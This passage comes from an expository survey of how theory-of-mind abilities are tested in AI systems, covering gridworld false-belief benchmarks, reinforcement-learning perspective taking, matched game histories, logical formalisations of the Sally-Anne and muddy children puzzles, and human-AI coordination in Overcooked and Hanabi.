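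But a critic can always propose a more complicated rule. Penn and Povinelli therefore asked for evidence that a subject needs to infer mental states, beyond whatever it could do without such inferences. One of their two proposals was to train the subject and then give it many systematically varied tests. In the first stage, the subject learns to fetch food with no rival present. In the second, it competes with a dominant rival and moves on only if it learns to give way. The third stage has at least eight conditions, which differ only in when the experimenter hides food, moves it or blocks the dominant's view. A subject following a simple rule might pass some of these conditions but is unlikely to pass all of them.

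A rule that passed all of these tests would have to keep track of who saw which event, in what order, and what happened afterwards, which is hard to distinguish from tracking beliefs. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* notes that it is difficult to find a test that both sides of the dispute would accept. A tester of AI systems can mostly leave this question open, because the level of concern depends on how far the skill transfers. A system that can exploit an opponent's ignorance in arrangements it has never encountered is a concern whether its method is called a belief or a rule, and it is more worrying than one that can do so only in familiar arrangements.

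### Standoff, with five boxes and two treats

In *Standoff* (2024), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues turned Penn and Povinelli's design into a benchmark for neural networks. A player and an opponent face each other across a small grid, with five boxes between them. A large and a small treat appear in turn, each visible briefly before a box covers it. Treats may then change boxes. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view of these events, and the player can see the wall. When the player and opponent are released, the opponent can reach any box first because it starts closer.

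The opponent is a short program. Its "belief" is a record of where it last saw each treat, and this record doesn't change while the wall is up. The opponent goes to where it last saw the large treat, or the small treat if it hasn't seen the large one, or the closest box if it has seen neither. The player should take the best treat that the opponent isn't going to take.

The researchers trained each network to identify the right box from the five steps before the release, rather than letting it learn by playing.

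Suppose the large treat goes into box 2 while the wall blocks the opponent's view. The wall then comes down, and the opponent sees the small treat go into box 4. The wall goes up again, and the two treats swap places, so the large treat is now in box 4 and the small one in box 2.

The opponent has never seen the large treat and thinks the only treat is the small one, in box 4. It will go there and get the large treat by accident, so the player should go to box 2 and take the small one.

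The treats move the same way in every row of the table, but the opponent's view differs. The large treat always ends up in box 4 and the small one in box 2.

| What the opponent saw | Where it goes | Best box for the player |
|---|---|---|
| Both placements and the swap | 4 | 2 (small treat) |
| Both placements but not the swap | 2 | 4 (large treat) |
| Only the small treat's placement | 4 | 2 (small treat) |
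| Nothing | its closest box, here an empty one | 4 (large treat) |

A player that always takes the large treat chooses correctly in two of the four rows. A player that takes it whenever the opponent missed something chooses correctly in three and fails only in the worked example. To get all four right, a player has to work out where the opponent will go.

The benchmark contains every combination of this kind that its rules allow. The opponent can see zero, one or two placements. There can be zero, one or two swaps, and the opponent can see any number of them, which makes 3 × 6 = 18 sets of tasks. Three special cases raise the number to 66: the first swap may exchange the two treats, the second treat may arrive only after the first swap, and the second swap may put a treat in the box that the first swap emptied. Distinguishing which treat comes first, which one moves first, and which placement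 or swap the opponent misses gives 296 event orderings. Varying how long events last and which boxes the treats occupy gives 47,040 different trials.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Michelson and colleagues sorted the trials by what the opponent believes. The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each of the two treats, which gives nine states. They trained small recurrent networks, with no special components for modelling minds, on different subsets of these states.

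Every network reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial it had trained on. Picking a box at random gives 20%, but this is a weak comparison because a player that ignores the opponent and always takes the large treat does much better. The high scores are also little evidence that the networks track the opponent's beliefs. Each network went through 1.28 million training examples, so one trained on the full set saw each trial about 27 times on average, and the researchers note that such a network may succeed by memorising rules for particular situations.

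The scores on belief states missing from training are the informative ones. One network trained on all the trials without an opponent and on those where the opponent knew where both treats were, much as Penn and Povinelli's subjects would have before the final stage. It did badly against uninformed or misinformed opponents. Networks transferred almost perfectly to new states where the same size of treat was usually the right choice, and poorly elsewhere. One would expect this if the network had learned "take the small treat if an opponent is present", which fits all of its training data.

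The networks had the most trouble transferring to a state where the opponent had never seen the large treat and was wrong about where the small one was. The opponent then goes to a box that doesn't contain the small treat but may happen to contain the large one, as in the worked example. Michelson and colleagues concluded that their networks tended to learn shallow patterns instead of making accurate inferences about the opponent.

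The conclusion is fair for these networks, but it doesn't show that a network of this kind can't track beliefs. If the training data fit both a simple rule and a complicated one, the network need not learn the complicated one. Chimpanzees come to the test with years of experience of other chimpanzees. A comparable test of a machine would use a frozen model that had played against many kinds of opponent before anyone thought of testing it.

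### Finding the step that fails

To find which part of the reasoning goes wrong, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda then split the task into modules in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (2025). Some modules detect where the treats are at each step, whether an opponent is present and whether its view is clear. Others turn this information into separate beliefs for the player and the opponent about where the treats are now. The last modules choose a box for the opponent and then the best remaining box for the player.

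With hand-written rules in every module, the system chose the right box in every trial, so it serves as a positive control and shows that the modules cover everything the task requires. The researchers then replaced one module at a time with a small neural network and trained that network only on whether the system's final choice of box was right.

The modules that track what the player can see generalised well, even from narrow training. The module that detects whether the opponent's view is blocked did worst. When it had trained only on simpler trials, the whole system scored between 40% and 52% on trials with more complex beliefs, including all the false beliefs. This module caused the failure, since every other module was working correctly or was a fixed rule.

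The step is simple, since the network only has to detect a wall in a certain place. But the simplest training sets contained either no opponent or one that knew everything, so detecting the wall never improved the network's choices. Chen and colleagues' observer had the same problem with the robot's view.

Simulation theory, the view in psychology that people understand others by imagining what they themselves would think in the same situation, suggests a remedy. The researchers imitated this by making the player's and opponent's modules share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the player learned about forming its own beliefs would then also apply to the opponent.

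Sharing did not improve the modules that locate treats or form beliefs, and it only marginally improved the decision modules and a version in which all the modules were learning. The player always sees everything, so it has no experience of missing an event. To provide that experience, the researchers hid parts of the scene from the player at random during training. This helped the module that locates treats but did not consistently help the others. No version generalised reliably to the complex belief trials.

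Michelson and colleagues point out that their modules were simple networks that learned only from correct answers, which is very different from how children learn about others. The result is therefore evidence against one simple way of building simulation into a network, but much weaker evidence about whether simulation theory explains how people understand each other.

### Agents that learned to take food out of sight

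Reinforcement learning is closer to how game agents usually learn. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Labash, Aru and colleagues trained a subordinate agent for 20 million steps in a grid with one piece of food and a dominant agent facing in some direction. The subordinate received +1000 for eating food outside the dominant's field of view, −1000 for eating food inside it, and −0.1 for every step.

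The best agents ate the food 93.38% of the time when the dominant could not see it and avoided it 99.3% of the time when the dominant could. Results depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the scene and the moves. The best agents saw the grid from their own position and moved relative to the direction they were facing. Agents with the same view that had to move by compass direction ate the food hidden from the dominant only 32.59% of the time.

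Testing the agents' vision alone gave the opposite ranking. Networks trained only to classify whether the dominant could see the food did better with a map-like view, passing 90% accuracy after four rounds of training. With the view from the agent's own position, they reached about 83% after twenty. So an agent can do badly on a player task because it can't turn the information it has into moves. The researchers checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal values. For three of the four types of agent, the probes could reliably detect whether the dominant saw the food, though only one type performed the task well.

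Because the agents used simpler cues and needed thousands of episodes of the task they were tested on, Labash and colleagues called the result "level 0" perspective taking and did not claim that the agents had reconstructed the dominant's view. (Psychologists call it level 1 when someone understands whether another person can see a thing, and level 2 when they understand how it looks to that person.) The dominant also never goes for the food, and the environment gives the penalty, so the agent's problem would be the same if the dominant were a lamp and lit food were poisonous. The task doesn't test for false beliefs, because only the dominant's present view matters, not what it saw earlier.

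### Closed cupboards in Overcooked

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) moves the Sally-Anne story into Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. The kitchen has eight cupboards whose contents are invisible until someone takes them out. One player stores three ingredients in three cupboards and leaves. The other moves them to randomly chosen cupboards and leaves too. When the first player returns, the researchers ask an "overseer" that has the whole history where this player will look for each ingredient and, as in the children's version, where the ingredients really are.

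The overseer was Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Over 50 runs, the original model scored 74% on the belief question and 88% on the question about the real locations. After training to represent a partner's reasoning internally, it scored 88% on both. Sivakumaran and colleagues infer that the training improved its understanding of others rather than its memory of the scene. But the original model also reached 88% on the belief question when it took a majority vote over three attempts, so inconsistency probably explains part of its lower score. The gain is also small, amounting to seven more right answers out of 50 if each run counts once.

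As it stands, this task asks the model to observe the game and answer in words, so an ordinary Overcooked agent couldn't take it. The cupboards are still useful because they can leave a cook with an outdated belief about where things are. That never happens in the standard version, where both cooks see the entire kitchen. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) limits what the cooks see in another way, using a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks on opposite sides lose sight of each other. The recipes need both onions and tomatoes, so each cook has to infer what the other is making from what is in the pot and which ingredients the other fetches.

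Agents from the standard game may have learned little about their partners' minds. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a language-model agent estimated how deeply its partners reasoned about others. It mostly classed a common type of reinforcement-learning agent as not modelling its partner, giving that option an average weight of 0.80 or 0.55, depending on how it updated its estimate. This is only indirect evidence, since agents that do and don't model their partners sometimes make the same move.

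### Matched states for an existing agent

A tester can build a test like these from a finished agent's own game. The tester needs two legal histories that end in the same physical position but leave the opponent with different information, so that the best move differs. The tester then runs the frozen agent through both and compares its choices.

This works only in games where the players can know different things, such as poker or strategy games where each side sees only the area around its own units. This requirement excludes chess and Go, so no matched pair of this kind exists for AlphaGo Zero.

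Suppose an agent in a strategy game has moved its army from the north gate of its base to the south gate. Two histories could have led to the same current map. In history A, an enemy scout watched the move, so the enemy will attack the north gate, and the agent should send troops back there. In history B, the scout saw the army at the north gate but left before the move. The enemy still thinks the north is well defended and will attack the south gate, where the army is waiting, so the agent should hold its position.

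If *a* is the best move after history A and *b* the best move after history B, a simple score is the average probability that the agent gives to the right move:

score = ½ × [P(a | A) + P(b | B)]

An agent that ignores what the enemy saw gives each move the same probability in both histories. Since a and b are different moves, P(a) and P(b) can't add up to more than 1, so this agent can't score above 0.5. This limit is the pair's domain baseline. Unlike the 20% for random choice in Standoff, it also holds for a strong player that ignores beliefs.

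One pair of histories is not enough, because the two have to differ in something the agent can observe, here the scout's presence. The agent might have learned to send troops north whenever a scout is near, without considering what the scout can see, which is Penn and Povinelli's objection again. The tester can answer it by adding a history C, in which the scout is still nearby during the move but a hill blocks its view. The right choice is then to hold, as in history B. The table compares three made-up agents.

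| Agent | A: scout saw the move, agent sends troops | B: scout had left, agent holds | C: hill blocked the scout, agent holds | Score for A and B | Score for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores scouts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reacts to any scout | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Follows the scout's line of sight | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second pair, unlike the first, distinguishes an agent that reacts to any scout from one that follows the scout's line of sight. In another useful game history, adapted from Hare and colleagues' replacement of the rival, the scout sees the move, but the agent destroys the scout before it can report back. A tester should also include an enemy that never saw the army, since an agent may handle an enemy's ignorance and still fail on its false beliefs.

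The tester must check that the best move differs between the two histories. They can play each candidate move many times from both histories, against the kind of opponent the agent trained with, and compare how often each move wins. If the agent learned by self-play, that opponent is a copy of itself. If the copy makes no use of what its scouts see, it will attack the same gate in both histories, so the best move will be the same and the pair tests nothing. The tester does find out, though, that the agent had little reason to learn about its opponents' information.

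The agent's options must also differ enough in value. In their 2022 paper on experimental designs, Michelson and colleagues give a rule for setting the rewards in Standoff. With *n* boxes, the large treat should be worth more than *n* times as much as the small one, because otherwise a player could do well by always taking the small treat and ignoring the opponent's beliefs. They also put a small penalty on empty boxes to discourage guessing. In an existing game, a tester can't change the rewards that shaped the agent, but can select positions where the wrong move is much worse than the right one. If the two moves are nearly equal in value, even an agent that tracks beliefs may choose either.

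Michelson and colleagues also require both players to decide in private, for the same reason that Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a head start. If the agent can wait and see which gate the enemy approaches, it can choose correctly without knowing what the enemy believes. Suitable positions are those where the agent has to commit first.

An agent with memory should play through the entire history instead of starting from the final position, because its record of what the scout saw may exist only in that memory. Ideally, the histories should resemble situations from its training, since it may play badly in an unfamiliar position for reasons unrelated to the opponent. Running a control model with random weights through the same pairs checks for errors in the set-up, and its score should average 0.5 or less. A scripted agent that stores what the enemy has seen can serve as the positive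 control, like the rule-based system that solved every Standoff trial.

An agent can score low even if it has information about what its opponent saw, because it may not act on that information. This could be true of Labash and colleagues' agents. If a tester has access to the model's internals, a linear probe for what the opponent has seen can help distinguish such an agent from one that lacks the information.

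## Belief problems written as formulas for theorem provers

To give a theorem prover a false-belief task, a tester has to write the story as a list of assumptions and a goal to prove, because the prover doesn't play against opponents or predict what people will do. Logicians have worked out several ways to do this. In all of them, the prover can't derive anything about what Sally, the character with the false belief, thinks until someone adds a premise about how beliefs work. Whoever writes that premise supplies the knowledge the test was meant to look for.

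### Belief as truth in every situation the agent considers possible

*Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, explains the standard definition of knowledge, which comes from a branch of logic that philosophers began to develop in the 1950s. An agent who lacks complete information considers several situations possible, which logicians call possible worlds. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all of them. Suppose Sally knows that her toy is in a red, a blue or a green box, and she sees that the red box is empty. Two worlds remain possible. She knows that the toy is not in the red box, because that is true in both, but she doesn't know that it is in the blue one.

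Nobody can know something false, so in the logic of knowledge the real world must be one of the worlds the agent considers possible. Belief is defined the same way, but without this requirement. After Anne has moved the toy, it is in the box in the real world, but it is in the basket in the only world that Sally considers possible.

If a tester uses the logic of knowledge for beliefs by mistake, a prover can deduce from "Sally believes that the toy is in the basket" that the toy is in the basket. In the story the toy is in the box, so the assumptions contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The prover could then prove both that Sally looks in the basket and that she looks in the box. Before scoring any proof, the tester should therefore check that the assumptions are consistent, which they can do by describing one situation in which all of them are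 true.

The definition also makes every agent an ideal reasoner. If a statement is true in all the worlds an agent considers possible, so is everything that follows from it, and the agent counts as believing all of that too. In an example from Bio and Khemlani's *Naïve epistemics* (2026), Olga knows that there is a queen in a deck of cards. Many such logics imply that she also knows there is a queen or a king in it, which people don't find a sensible conclusion.

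### The Sally-Anne story as axioms and a goal

A simple version needs only two moments. At moment 1, Sally puts the toy in the basket. At moment 2, Anne has moved it to the box while Sally was out, and Sally is about to look for it. Four relations are enough:

- In(x, n): the toy is in container x at moment n.
- Sees(n): Sally sees where the toy goes at moment n.
- Bel(x, n): Sally believes at moment n that the toy is in x.
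- Looks(x): Sally looks in x.

The story then consists of four facts, In(basket, 1), Sees(1), In(box, 2) and not Sees(2), plus a rule that Sally acts on her belief: if Bel(x, 2), then Looks(x).

A prover can derive neither Looks(basket) nor Looks(box) from these assumptions, because none of them connects what happened to what Sally believes. Here are two candidates for the missing premise.

Under the *seeing rule*, a person's beliefs change only through what they see. If Sees(n) and In(x, n), then Bel(x, n). If Bel(x, n) and not Sees(n+1), then Bel(x, n+1).

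The *fact rule* is that beliefs follow the facts. If In(x, n), then Bel(x, n).

| Step | With the seeing rule | With the fact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sally saw the toy go into the basket, so Bel(basket, 1) | The toy is in the box at moment 2, so Bel(box, 2) |
| 2 | She did not see the move, so Bel(basket, 2) | She acts on her belief, so Looks(box) |
| 3 | She acts on her belief, so Looks(basket) | |

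Both proofs are correct, and any competent prover will find them. Success shows only that the prover can chain three rules together, because the proofs don't depend on Sally being a person.

### Where published versions put the psychology

In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander works through the story in dynamic epistemic logic, which adds actions to the logic of belief. Each action is a diagram of possible events, with arrows showing which event each agent thinks is happening. The diagram for Anne moving the toy has two events, "the toy moves to the box", which really happens, and "nothing happens". From the real event, Anne's arrow leads back to the same event, while Sally's leads to "nothing happens". Combining this diagram with the earlier situation gives two worlds, the real one with the toy in the box and another with the toy in the basket. Sally considers only the second possible, so Bolander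 can predict that she will look in the basket.

Bolander then points out that if Sally never leaves the room and Anne moves the toy in front of her, the same diagram still makes Sally believe that nothing happened, because its arrows were drawn on the assumption that she would miss the move. He fixes this by adding statements about who is watching whom, and a general rule that agents who see the actor come to believe the result of the action, while agents who don't see the actor think that nothing happened. The same rule then handles both stories. A tester should include the story in which Sally stays as a control, since a formalisation that gives the right answer only when she is away has the answer built in. The seeing rule above passes this check, because if Sees(2) is true, it gives Bel(box, 2), and nothing carries the old belief forward.

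Another rule he discusses, related to the fact rule, has an agent assume that everyone else believes whatever it believes. A child who follows this rule and has seen the toy go into the box must conclude that Sally believes it is there. Thinking that Sally also believes the toy is in the basket would credit her with contradictory beliefs, so the rule makes it impossible to attribute a false belief to anyone. An agent that had itself lost track of the toy would still answer "in the basket" and pass, but the usual control question about where the toy really is rules this out. For a prover, the matching control is to ask for a proof of In(box, 2) and check that In(basket, 2) can't be proved.

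Other systems have used the seeing rule under other names. In *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013), Braüner derives the correct answer step by step using a "principle of inertia", by which a belief persists unless there is a belief to the contrary. Bolander also lists a 2008 version by Arkoudas and Bringsjord, written in the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects. He credits Stenning and van Lambalgen (2008) with a detailed logical analysis, but not a full formalisation. A simulated reasoner from 2013 is given a list of who observes whom at each point of the story. Bolander counts this as extra help, because in the children's version the listener has to work it out.

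Once the premises are in place, a theorem prover can solve even very difficult belief problems. According to *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, an automated reasoner called ShadowProver made it possible to simulate false-belief tasks of any level. A second-level task asks what Anne thinks Sally believes, and a third-level task adds another person. Few adults could follow a tenth-level story. ShadowProver gets a perfect score because people wrote a correct account of belief and the program applied it without mistakes.

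### Two muddy children

The muddy children puzzle is the other standard exercise in this logic. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces versions of it through two centuries of publications and describes its origin as unclear. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks them repeatedly whether they know if they are muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time, and they reason perfectly.

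There are four possible worlds, and the father's statement rules out the one where both are clean.

| Alice | Bob | Alice's first answer | Bob's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | clean | yes | no |
| clean | muddy | no | yes |
| muddy | muddy | no | no |

A child who sees a clean forehead knows at once that their own is muddy. In the real situation, both children see mud, so both say no. Their answers rule out every row but the last, so when the father asks again, both say yes. With more children, if *k* are muddy, every child says no the first *k* − 1 times, and the muddy ones say yes the *k*th time.

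The father told the children something both already knew, but his announcement let Alice know that Bob knew it. Before he spoke, she thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know that anyone was muddy. *Reasoning About Knowledge* explains that the father has to speak in public. If he told each child the same thing privately, Alice would learn nothing about Bob, and neither child would ever work out the answer.

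The solution also depends on premises about the children. Alice can only use Bob's "no" if she knows that he is truthful, heard the father and can reason. As with Sally, the logic doesn't include these premises, and they are often false for real people.

Economists have tested this by having people play the puzzle for money, as the "dirty faces" game. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) reanalysed an experiment by Bayer and Chan in which a computer gave each player a dirty face with probability 2/3. A player who correctly claimed a dirty face won 100 units, and one who did so wrongly lost 400. In the two-player game, a player who sees a dirty face, and whose partner makes no claim in the first period, should claim a dirty face in the second. Players did so in 62% of 170 such choices. Across this experiment and an earlier one, about half of the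 subjects failed to make two steps of reasoning.

Some players who kept quiet may have had good reason. The payoffs make a claim worthwhile only if the player is more than 80% sure. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob reasons correctly with probability one third and otherwise picks at random. His silence then makes her exactly 80% sure that her face is dirty, so she would only break even by claiming it. If she trusts him any less, she should stay silent. But Lin cites a later experiment in which people still failed against perfectly rational robots, so doubt about the partner can't be the whole explanation. Other experiments linked failure to cognitive ability.

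A prover that solves the puzzle for ten children therefore models two adults incorrectly. If it gave the ideal choice a probability of 0.99, its average log loss on those 170 choices would be about 2.5 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing at random. A predictor that gave the ideal choice a probability of 0.62 would score 0.96 bits.

### Tests that withhold the premise

If the premise contains the knowledge being tested, a tester can leave that knowledge out and see whether the prover supplies it. The three tests below are constructed examples, not published experiments.

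**Choosing between rival axioms.** The tester includes both the seeing rule and the fact rule among the assumptions and sets the goal "Looks(basket) or Looks(box)". Proving either half is enough, so the half the prover proves shows which rule it used. The tester must leave out the natural assumption that Sally looks in only one place, because it would make the two rules contradict each other. Half of the problems should put the box first, in case the prover tends to try the left-hand side first. The two proofs should also be equally long. In the table above, the fact rule needs two steps and the seeing rule three, so a prover that favors short proofs would appear to reason about Sally as a three-year-old does. Adding a harmless step to the fact rule removes the difference.

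**Comparing the probability given to each rule.** Many provers write proofs one symbol at a time and assign a probability to each symbol. The tester can give such a prover the facts of the story and measure the surprisal of each rule as the next line, which is higher when the prover gives the rule a lower probability. Longer formulas tend to have higher surprisal because they contain more symbols, so the tester also measures each rule's surprisal after a control list, which contains the same symbols in shuffled positions. The table uses made-up numbers.

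| Rule | Surprise after the story | Surprise after the shuffled list | Reduction due to the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing rule | 30 bits | 36 bits | 6 bits |
| Fact rule | 18 bits | 20 bits | 2 bits |

The fact rule is less surprising in both contexts because it is shorter. But the story makes the seeing rule less surprising by 6 bits and the fact rule by only 2, which suggests that the prover associates the story with the seeing rule.

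**Proposing lemmas.** Some provers invent their own intermediate statements or whole conjectures. The tester can supply the facts without either rule and collect the general rules that the prover proposes about Bel. A second prover can check which proposals are equivalent to the seeing rule, which to the fact rule, and which are useless. The tester shouldn't set Looks(basket) as the goal, because that gives away the answer and the prover only has to find a way to reach it.

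Two axioms are a crude choice, and richer alternatives are becoming available. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing theories of mind as small programming languages with built-in words such as "knows" and "wants". The researchers describe one language for a typical adult and another for a hypothetical three-year-old who can't represent false beliefs. They hope to use such languages to compare the theories held by children, other primates and AI systems. A tester could check which of the two languages better predicts a model's answers across a set of stories.

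It is also unclear which rule a test should count as correct. The seeing rule is right about Sally, but adults reasoning about such cases often use something close to the fact rule. Bio and Khemlani asked people what follows from puzzles such as this one. Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library. The password is therefore "pear", but Taylor has no way to know it. Participants still said the character had such knowledge on 33% of trials in which the character had no access to the evidence, compared with 54% of trials in which the character did. So a model with detailed knowledge of people would use the seeing rule to predict where Sally looks, and would expect many observers to get her beliefs wrong.

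### What happens when the names are removed

A prover trained on English text may recognise the words "Sally", "basket" and "believes" and reproduce the answer to a famous story. The tester should therefore replace every name with an arbitrary symbol, delete comments, shuffle the order of the assumptions, and average the score over several such versions. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) contains a version that is already almost free of such words. It uses only two letters, p for "Sally is in the room" and t for "the toy is in the basket", and four events that make them true or false. Comparing scores on the named and renamed versions shows how much the score depends on the words.

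Renaming has a drawback, however, because without the names the seeing rule also describes a memory cell in a computer. The rule becomes: if R(n) and Q(x, n), then T(x, n); if not R(n+1) and T(x, n), then T(x, n+1). A memory cell likewise stores its input when the write signal is on and keeps its old value when the signal is off. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin and his co-authors, ascribes knowledge even to wires, on the grounds that this is useful for analysing complicated systems. A prover trained on proofs about circuits might therefore prefer the seeing rule without having learned anything specific to people. At most, it would have the most general kind of social knowledge, about how any agent's information lags behind events.

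A tester learns even less from a prover with no preference. Nothing in the renamed formulas shows that T stands for a belief, so a prover that understood beliefs might not recognise that the question was about them. The named version does show this, but only to a prover that can read the names. The tests in the previous section therefore work best on provers that know some English, and a tester can question those provers more directly.

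As the opening section noted, many provers are language models that learn from ordinary text before they specialise in proofs. Formal proof libraries can add more English, because mathematicians write comments and give their theorems descriptive names. A prover that accepts only Lean as input may still retain much of what it learned from such text, so the tester first needs to find out what text it was trained on. If there was much, the tester can question the underlying language model in English, or measure how well the prover itself predicts English text. The agent that starts from the axioms and practises on its own conjectures is a better example of a prover without a language interface, but its results on renamed formulas are also the hardest to interpret.

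### A transformer trained only on Sally-Anne stories

One way to avoid the problem of earlier exposure to text is to train a network from scratch on belief problems alone. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, did this with a transformer of about 370 million parameters. Its input was very restricted English. A program filled in sentence templates from a list of 12 names, 10 containers and 4 objects to make stories in which people enter a room, move an object and leave. The network trained on over a million of these stories in every setting.

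The training questions were all first-order, such as "Where does Oliver think the ball is?" Wang and Wang then tested the network on second-order questions, such as "Where does Oliver think Jack thinks the ball is?", and third-order questions. The network answered first-order questions almost perfectly. With three containers, it got between 56% and 79% of second-order questions and between 46% and 69% of third-order questions right, compared with 33% for random guessing. Wang and Wang conclude that understanding of higher-order beliefs can emerge spontaneously from first-order training, much as it does in children.

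Random guessing is too weak a comparison, because a network can answer every first-order question without tracking who saw what. In the published procedure for generating stories, each person moves the object just before leaving, so they believe it is in the container mentioned in the sentence with their name. The network only has to find that sentence.

The same habit often gives the right answer to second-order questions. Under Wang and Wang's rule, the right answer is Jack's belief if Oliver was still in the room when Jack left, and Oliver's own belief otherwise. Oliver was still there in only 23% to 40% of cases, depending on the setting, so a network that ignored Jack and gave Oliver's own belief would usually be right. The table compares the reported scores with those two such shortcuts would get, assuming people choose among the three containers at random.

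| People in the story | Departures witnessed | Network, second-order | Always the first person's belief | Always the second person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 53% |

(A witnessed departure is one person seeing another leave, so several people can witness the same exit.)

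In five of the six settings the network did worse than the rule "answer for the first person named", and in the other it did about one point better. Its scores look like those of a network that sometimes follows the first name and sometimes the second. Larger versions, with about a billion parameters, stabilised above 80%, which is still within the range of scores for that rule. The network may have learned something about nested beliefs, but these scores are not evidence for it. A fairer test would consist of the questions where both names matter (Oliver saw Jack leave and the two hold different beliefs) and an equal number where Oliver had already gone. Always answering for the first person named, or always for the second, would then be right on half the questions.

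## Playing with human partners

Many game agents can play on a team, where success depends partly on a teammate's habits, so a tester can use team play to check whether an agent knows how humans play its game. The tester freezes an agent trained by self-play, pairs it with people or with a model fitted to records of human play, and compares the team's score with the score the agent gets when paired with a copy of itself. If the first score is much lower, the agent may lack conventions that human players share.

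### Why the game has to be cooperative

Self-play agents can beat people at Go without ever training against them, so their wins are poor evidence that they know anything about people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain why with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In the competitive game, the agent assumes its opponent will play the best reply, so it picks a branch that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if a human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it assumes its partner will play perfectly, so it picks the branch where the team could earn 8 points, but the team gets only 1 if a human partner blunders.

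Even two perfect players can fail to cooperate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, and the pair always scores 1. Two agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, and on average they score 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that strangers can single out.

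An agent can find that lever by reasoning, without knowing anything about people. But Hu and colleagues also mention a classic puzzle about where to meet a friend you have lost in New York, which people answer from shared knowledge of the city that they couldn't get by reasoning about the rules. It is difficult to test for this kind of knowledge because an agent's score with people can also depend on how well it does the kind of reasoning that finds the lever.

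### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, the kitchen game that later researchers used for the cupboard test. The cooks make onion soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained an imitation model, a network that predicts a human player's next action, on each half. They used one model as a training partner for a new agent and the other in place of people in the tests.

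Agents trained only with themselves or with a small population of similar agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the human stand-in, they struggled even to match the score of a plain imitation model. The agent trained with the other imitation model did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent with the human-like training partner scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The self-play agents' behaviour suggests they had not learned how people play. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, while people used both. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

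The gap was smaller with real people than with the imitation model. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' odd habits during the game and worked around them, which a fixed model can't do. If so, a human partner who adapts can make an agent seem to know more about people than it does.

They also raised another explanation for the whole result. An imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so practising with an imitation model exposes an agent to more situations. The benefit might come from this variety and have nothing to do with people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also make agents more robust, but it had not solved the problem.

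### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in order, and players can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Experienced players therefore agree on extra meanings for hints. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play invented private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second".

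These agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with a copy of themselves and 2.52 when paired with an agent from a separate training run. No humans played in either case, so missing human conventions can't be the only cause of the drop. Hu and colleagues addressed the problem with other-play, which shuffles the colours separately for each player during training so that codes tied to a particular colour stop working. This raised the score between separate runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also trained on an extra task about which cards are playable.

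They then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with each of two bots. A different person played the same deck with the other bot, and the order of the bots alternated.

| Bot | Beside a copy | Beside people | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.99 | 9.15 | 85% |
| Other-play | about 24 | 15.75 | 45% |

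The other-play bot scored over six points more with people than the self-play bot did, though it had never seen a human game, so at least that much of the self-play bot's deficit came from private codes. It is unclear how much of the remaining shortfall is due to human conventions, because the club members were also weaker players than the bots.

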